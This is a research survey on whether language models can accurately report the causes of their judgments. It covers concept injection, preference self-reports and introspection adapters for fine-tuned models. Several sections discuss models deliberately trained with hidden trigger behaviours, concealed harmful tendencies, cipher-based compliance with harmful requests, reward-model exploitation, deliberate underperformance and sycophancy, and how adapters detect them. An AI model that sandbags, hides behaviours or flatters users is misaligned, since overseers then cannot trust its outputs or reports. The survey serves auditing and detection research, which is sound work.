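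The training transferred unevenly to other kinds of information. A Qwen3 8B model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting search tools and other outside tools, falling from 72% to 53%, because it had learned to credit either the user or nobody. Training on four kinds of information helped with some new kinds, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model).

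The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3 8B to acknowledge the suggestion's influence in its private reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 74% in that reasoning but only 50% in the final answer that the user reads.

### Causes that nobody planted

In that study, the researchers knew which part of the prompt to remove. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for causes in ordinary conversations. An investigating model reads many answers to the same prompt and picks out something unexpected, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new answers to each version.

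In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions and trained two Qwen models to answer them about their own behaviour. They became much better at predicting the effects of edits, including on a kind of conversation absent from their training. The models also improved on a test close to moral judgment. In that test, a model receives a post from someone asking whether they behaved badly, along with the user's opinion, and predicts whether its verdict would change without that opinion.

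But the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without access to the models' internals. The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training had taught them facts about a model's behaviour that another model could learn from the same data.

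Open-ended explanations were harder to train than yes-or-no answers. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 59% to 68% at attributing its answer to a planted hint, but the 8-billion-parameter one didn't improve. On ordinary conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A user who can't rerun the prompt should therefore be wary of trusting an explanation because it sounds precise.

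### Evidence that models can read their internal states

None of this rules out privileged access. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own responses and found that the models did this better than other models trained on the same evidence. As Karvonen and colleagues note, the advantage did not appear for hints planted in the prompt, and later work on such hints has disagreed.

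Lindsey tried a more direct test, which he calls *concept injection*. He changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. He obtained a vector for "all caps" by subtracting the activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters. He then added the vector to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

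Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have invented the rest of what they said about the experience.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account evidently depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The second account was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention, so a model can have access to an internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

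### Objections to calling it introspection

Song and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. A self-report should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less. Asking a different model takes about as much compute as asking the model itself, so Blandfort and Pawar's self-reports fail this standard.

Singh and colleagues examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, a model read short descriptions of everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. Each description had a label calculated from the model's own activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels of new descriptions. They found that simple classifiers could match the model using only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer. When they calculated labels from activations in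 a way unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label. Both results suggest that the model had been classifying the descriptions rather than its own states.

The other experiment, Lindsey's, compared normal trials only with injected ones, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd, without recognizing that anyone had changed its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models this way, and they might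 have done better.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an internal change can be introspection even if the model detects it as an anomaly. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open models found the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. Putting the concept's name into the text at that position, with no injection, rarely led the models to report it, so they weren't just pointing to an odd word.

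Zou and colleagues also identified part of the mechanism behind these reports. A small group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) affected whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it reported. When the researchers redirected those heads to a different position, the model usually reported that one instead. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states. However, the task was artificial, and the researchers had selected the concepts because the models located them well.

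Asking about a state may also change it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied four states, including happiness and interest, in eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They estimated each state from the model's activations during a conversation, then asked the model to rate it from 0 to 9. Asking moved the estimate by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Where estimates and ratings were clearly related, the estimate from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the estimate from after it explained 13.6%.

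These were states like happiness rather than verdicts. But if a user asks how confident the model was when it called her argument sound, the number it gives may also describe its state after her question. To measure the earlier state, an experimenter would do better to look directly at the probabilities the model assigned to "sound" and "unsound" in its original answer.

### From an internal state to its origin

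A model that could read its own states perfectly might report that it had represented the user as proud, and that this had pushed it towards approval. It would still have identified only a prompt cause of its judgment, not a training cause.

Tools that read a model's activations from outside don't reliably reveal even which parts of a prompt caused its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an investigating model three such tools, and none helped it predict which edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. One tool, the *natural-language autoencoder*, turns an activation into an English description. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that this part caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

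Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the tool's training doesn't require correct explanations. A second network has to rebuild the activation from the description, and a description can be good enough for that without being right about what the activation does.

They also recount a case in which such descriptions did help developers find a training cause. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, but not why. This prompted the developers, who had access to the training data, to look for a reason, and they found faulty fine-tuning examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

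### Scoring a model's account of its training

None of these experiments asked a model which training stage or data had produced a judgment and then checked the answer. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude training data from their definition of an explanation. A proper test would need judgments whose training causes the experimenters had confirmed by retraining the model.

Experimenters could train forty copies of one checkpoint, each to apply a moral principle, such as that nobody can wrong the dead. Twenty copies would learn their principles from essays that defend them, and the other twenty from preference pairs in which only the chosen answer applies the principle. For each copy, the experimenters would repeat the training without the essays or pairs to confirm that the verdict changed. They would then ask every copy, in a new conversation, whether essays or preference comparisons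 had produced its verdict.

A copy that always blames preference training would sound well informed, but a group of such copies would score 50%. For forty independent guesses, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.079,$$

or about 8 percentage points. A score of 60% could easily be luck, while 70% would be fairly convincing. Asking one copy a hundred times would be no substitute, because all the questions would concern the same training history. Each copy would also need its own principle, or the twenty copies in a group might all succeed or fail for the same reason.

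A copy trained on the essays may guess that the principle came from text just because it is familiar. To control for this, the experimenters could give the other group essays that describe the principle without defending it, and check that these essays alone don't change the verdict. They should also ask the starting checkpoint the same question, to see what a model would guess without either kind of training.

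The copies could still score well by relying on something an outsider can see. To check this, the experimenters would have another model read each copy's verdicts on a range of arguments and guess the cause. If it did as well as the copies, the copies' answers would be useful but would not be evidence of privileged access. Evidence from inside the network could also help. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found signs that accurate self-reports by models with planted preferences share an internal cause with the behaviour they describe.

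A model might struggle to identify the causes of its judgments more accurately than the outside guesser. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had helped explain a model's behaviour, and reported that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Two of the causes were in the training data. Half-translated examples had led to the Russian answers, and in the other case the model had memorized a problem with the wrong solution.

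## Training models to report what fine-tuning changed

Models that haven't been trained to predict their own tendencies do it poorly, but developers could try to teach the skill. To score a model's reports, they need to know its tendencies already, so they plant some. For example, they might fine-tune a model on verdicts that approve of any argument with numbered premises, then check that it does the same with new arguments. They then ask it, in a new conversation, whether anything about its verdicts is unusual. The training examples never describe the tendency, and the new conversation contains none of the model's verdicts, so the model can't repeat a description it has read or infer one from its earlier answers.

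Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and the models could then report which tendency they had. But "risk-seeking" is a broad label, and a model could pick the right label out of two without knowing much about how it makes decisions.

### Reporting random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models to report numerically what they had learned. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as choosing a condo as Macbeth. Each character judged options by five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never stated the weights.

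Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for quiet, and each attribute ranges from 0 to 1. A condo with 0.5 for light and 0.1 for quiet scores 40 − 4 = 36. One with 0.9 for light and 1.0 for quiet scores 72 − 40 = 32. Macbeth chooses the first condo, which common sense would not predict, because the second is both brighter and quieter.

After fine-tuning, the researchers used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine choosing for each character and report only the weights. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so background knowledge can't explain the result.

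Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

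This is encouraging because developers most want to find biases that nobody planted, but it is also harder to interpret. A model could not guess random weights, but its views about cereal probably follow common sense, so another model might report them just as accurately.

### Did fine-tuning store a description?

Fine-tuning on the choices may also have stored a fact about the weights that the model later retrieves, much as a person can state her blood group correctly without examining her blood. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have acquired a disposition to report the weights correctly without introspecting. Singh and colleagues likewise distinguish stored self-knowledge from monitoring a decision as it happens.

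Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to make the choices about equally well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. At an early checkpoint in a separate run of the largest model, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn a preference without being able to describe it accurately, so a wrong report doesn't show that the preference is absent.

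The researchers also found that, in the later checkpoint, the preferences depended on layers five or six positions earlier in the network. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained all the layers.

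They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting one model in each pair from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. The components that mattered for choosing were more similar to those that mattered for reporting in the accurate reporters (an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 means identical) than in the inaccurate reporters (0.08).

This is evidence against a separate stored description, because choosing and reporting could then have depended on different components. But all the accurate reporters came from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the other, so the similarity could reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. A model could also use the same stored fact both to choose and to report.

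### One adapter for thousands of models

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a separate component to produce the reports. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to a model. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model, gave each copy $M_i$ a known change, and wrote a correct description $y_i$. They then trained a single adapter $A$ to minimize

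$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the copy with the adapter attached and $q$ is a question about the change. Only the adapter's weights change during this training. Because the question is the same for every copy, the adapter can produce different correct answers only by using differences between the copies.

In their first experiment, each of 4,760 copies was trained to mention one topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a particular code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies, then applied it to the other 100 and asked each what topic it had been trained on. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen3 4B, the average was 4.76. Asking the copies without the adapter gave 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38.

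In the second experiment, each copy learned to write 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and an adapter that had to recover the headline scored 4.22. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, so neither was useful on the other's task.

The adapters also couldn't report the three-digit codes that triggered the copies' behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter for this task on each of five models, and none got any of the 100 test cases right. They suggest that the task may be inherently harder because it may require working backwards through the computation that recognizes the code. If a sycophantic model approves of arguments only when the user is proud of them, an adapter might likewise report the approval but not that it depends on the user's pride.

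### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. They built their main adapters as follows:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. The behaviours included odd habits, harmful roles, fixed rules for making choices, and responses to hidden triggers.
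2. They wrote descriptions of each behaviour in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. They trained one adapter to make each copy describe its behaviour when asked general questions about itself.
4. They collected reports from copies they had held back from the previous step, and had a language model score each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then used DPO to favour accurate reports over invented ones. The preferred report in each pair scored at least 7, and the other scored at least two points lower.
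5. They attached the finished adapter to models that other researchers had built, or that they had trained in quite different ways.

Step 4 improved accuracy both on behaviours like those in training and on unfamiliar models. Among Qwen3 models trained without this step, correct reports on held-out behaviours also rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

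These are the results of the main tests on unfamiliar models:

| Models | What the researchers measured | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide one of 14 concerning behaviours | How often an investigating agent named the behaviour in ten guesses | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to obey harmful requests written in cipher | How often one of five guesses was correct | 57.8% | None reported |
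| 1 model trained to exploit reward-model errors | How many of 52 behaviours it admitted over 100 questions | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models trained to underperform deliberately | Share of answers claiming some such behaviour | 33.0% | 15.8% on models that didn't do this |

The first two percentages were measured with several guesses allowed, so they don't show how reliable a single report is. For the cipher models, only 7% to 28% of individual reports were correct. No report mentioned the cipher, although the reports did reveal that the models would obey harmful requests.

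The third row covers an open copy of the model from the blind auditing game. With the adapter attached, the model reported 15 behaviours that its trainers had taught directly and one that it had only generalized to. But it never reported that it was trying to satisfy reward models, the common cause that the human teams had to find. The adapter had been trained to describe one behaviour per model, so it had not been trained to explain why several occurred together.

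### When the adapter invents a behaviour

If one model in ten deliberately underperforms, the rates in the last row of the table imply that a claim of underperformance would be true only about 19% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would underperform and 33 of them would say so in a given answer, while about 142 of the other 900 would falsely make the same claim.

Many of those claims also followed the adapter's training examples too closely. According to them, the model would answer certain questions wrongly unless the user supplied a password, but neither model behaved that way. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the adapter may have reacted to an incidental feature the models shared with its training examples.

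The choice of training examples can also bias the reports. When the researchers added models with harmless roles to an adapter's training, the share of correct reports on one group of harmful models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect the added examples biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. An auditor could therefore get a more reassuring report on the same model by using a different adapter.

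In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with hidden behaviours and one without. The rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and the details of fine-tuning. Where the adapter identified no real behaviour, more than 95% of its reports described behaviours that the model didn't have.

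Their alternative is to train a new adapter for each model, using the data that produced the change. They average the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and subtract the average on ordinary prompts, which gives a direction that represents what fine-tuning changed. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the loss keeps the model from performing the behaviour when it should describe it, for example by replying in French instead of reporting that it switches to French.

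This method found all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński also found that it could reveal broadly harmful behaviour that wasn't obvious from the training data. However, the training questions include openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that", which presuppose there is something to report. A developer investigating a bad judgment wouldn't know in advance whether there was. She would also need the fine-tuning data, although a few hundred examples would be enough to compute the direction.

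### Side effects that nobody planted

All these adapters learned from deliberately taught behaviours. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked at unintended changes instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. People had made these versions for a wide range of purposes, many unrelated to safety.

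The researchers tested each fine-tuned version and its original model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud, cyberattacks and copyright infringement. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. If the original averaged 1.4 on fraud and the fine-tuned version averaged 2.1, the fine-tuned version was riskier in that category by 0.7 points. The adapter then had to report the change in words, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier", without seeing the replies.

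They also designed a *delta-aware* adapter. In each layer of a fine-tuned model, the original weights turn the input $x$ into $W_0x$, and fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta h$. A standard introspection adapter adds a further term that depends only on $x$:

$$h = W_0x + \Delta h + BAx.$$

The delta-aware adapter reads the original output and the update separately:

$$h = W_0x + B\left[A_1\,\text{LN}(W_0x);\; A_2\,\text{LN}(\Delta h)\right].$$

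The matrices $A$, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B$ are trainable. The semicolon joins two lists of numbers into one, and LN rescales each list so that a small update still has an effect when the output is large.

For comparison, Yoshida and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the change from the model's internal states. These scores combine accuracy with a measure that gives rare labels equal weight, averaged over both model families:

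| Test | Always the most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The delta-aware adapter helped most when both the model and the category were new, which is the situation a developer is most likely to face. In that setting, it correctly reported whether Qwen models had become safer, riskier or neither 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer. The gain was smaller on Gemma models, where the adapter was correct 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the most common answer.

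An adapter can also write a longer description, which the probe can't do. The delta-aware adapter's descriptions scored higher than the standard adapter's in all three tests for both model families. But the study covers only willingness to help with harmful requests, so it doesn't show that an adapter could report a change in how a model judges arguments.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

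If models have privileged access to their own workings, training should make a model better at explaining itself than at explaining a different model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on three tasks: describing what kind of text activates a given feature inside a model, predicting how the model's output would change if someone replaced part of its activations, and predicting how its answer to an exam question would change if someone removed a hint. The researchers obtained the correct answers for training by experiment or from existing interpretability methods.

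After training, Qwen3 8B gave exactly right answers about how hints affected it 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same questions about Qwen, was exactly right 58.1% of the time. On questions about replaced activations, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9% on hints and 5.0% on activations.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Karvonen and colleagues, who trained the same two models, that each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The tasks may explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' hint test, the explaining model also had to predict what the answer would be without the hint. Qwen can do this by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to guess Qwen's answer. The edits in Karvonen and colleagues' study affected whole conversations, which are harder for a model to simulate in a single step.

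The feature descriptions suggest another explanation for success at this kind of task, which is that the explainer may only need activations similar to those of the model it describes. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when describing its own features, and the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 on the same features, so the explainer doesn't have to be the same model. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B, whose activations have a different format, scored 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two formats.

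The researchers changed the explainer's weights during training but kept the target fixed, so by the end, Qwen was explaining a slightly outdated version of itself.

### The model's report or a reading of its weights

A fine-tuned model that describes its behaviour with an adapter attached may already have the information and need only a little help to state it. Alternatively, the adapter may work as a decoder that detects traces of fine-tuning and translates them into words.

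The success of very small adapters supports the first account. On Qwen3 14B, Shenoy and colleagues more than doubled the rate of correct reports by adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer. A single vector has little room for a decoder, so the model must have found and described the behaviour largely on its own.

The delta-aware adapter looks more like a decoder. $\Delta h$ reaches the rest of the network only after passing through the adapter, whereas in the fine-tuned model it enters directly. The network that produces the report is therefore the original model plus an adapter that reads the changes. When Yoshida and colleagues also added $\Delta h$ directly, one measure of accuracy on new Qwen models and categories fell from 32.5 to 26.6, although results varied considerably between runs.

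In Goel and colleagues' experiments, every copy of the model received the same question, so an input-only classifier couldn't match the adapter, and success required information from inside the model. But Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states, rather than just be affected by them. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size, which could be accurate without monitoring anything as an internal state. An adapter could name a model's favourite topic in a similar way. Goel and colleagues note that it may only need to trigger a version of the hidden behaviour, so a model that favours basketball would output "basketball". They leave open whether their adapter mainly reads weights or activations.

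A developer can use an accurate report whichever account is right. The difference matters more to the user with the argument about the dead promisee, because her assistant has no adapter attached. The adapters' success therefore gives her no reason to trust what the assistant tells her about itself.

### A change without its cause

At best, an adapter could report that the model approves of arguments when their authors are proud of them. Like a model diff, that would identify the change but not the data or objective that caused it. For example, some of the 56 models with hidden behaviours learned them from example conversations and others from invented documents. A model that defers to users should get the same description either way, because the grading doesn't depend on how it learned to defer.

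When Goel and colleagues asked "What topic were you trained on?", the right answer was the topic that the copy favoured, although the question seems to be about the data. For the cat-loving model, the right answer would be "cats", even though it was trained on number sequences. The headline adapter comes closer to describing the data, because a headline summarizes the stories that a copy was trained on. That works only because the data and what the model learned from it have the same content.

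Adapters are also less effective at getting models to report tendencies that predate fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours, one of which was giving uniformly positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When they introduced the behaviours after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of reports were correct. When the behaviours were already in the model from which they made all the training copies, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. These lower rates are still notable because the models never reported either behaviour without an adapter. But an original model with an adapter also reports many behaviours it doesn't have, which would make a real bias from pretraining hard to pick out.

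Researchers could train an adapter to report causes by changing the labels. They could teach the same behaviours to some copies of a model by SFT and to others by DPO, then train the adapter to name the method. If it succeeded on new behaviours, it would be reporting a training stage. Researchers would need to compare it with a simple classifier that takes the weight differences as input. A finished assistant would be a harder case because it has been through both stages.

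Li and colleagues suggest training models to summarize the training examples that influenced them. The labels for this training would have to come from a method such as influence functions, so the model would also learn that method's mistakes.
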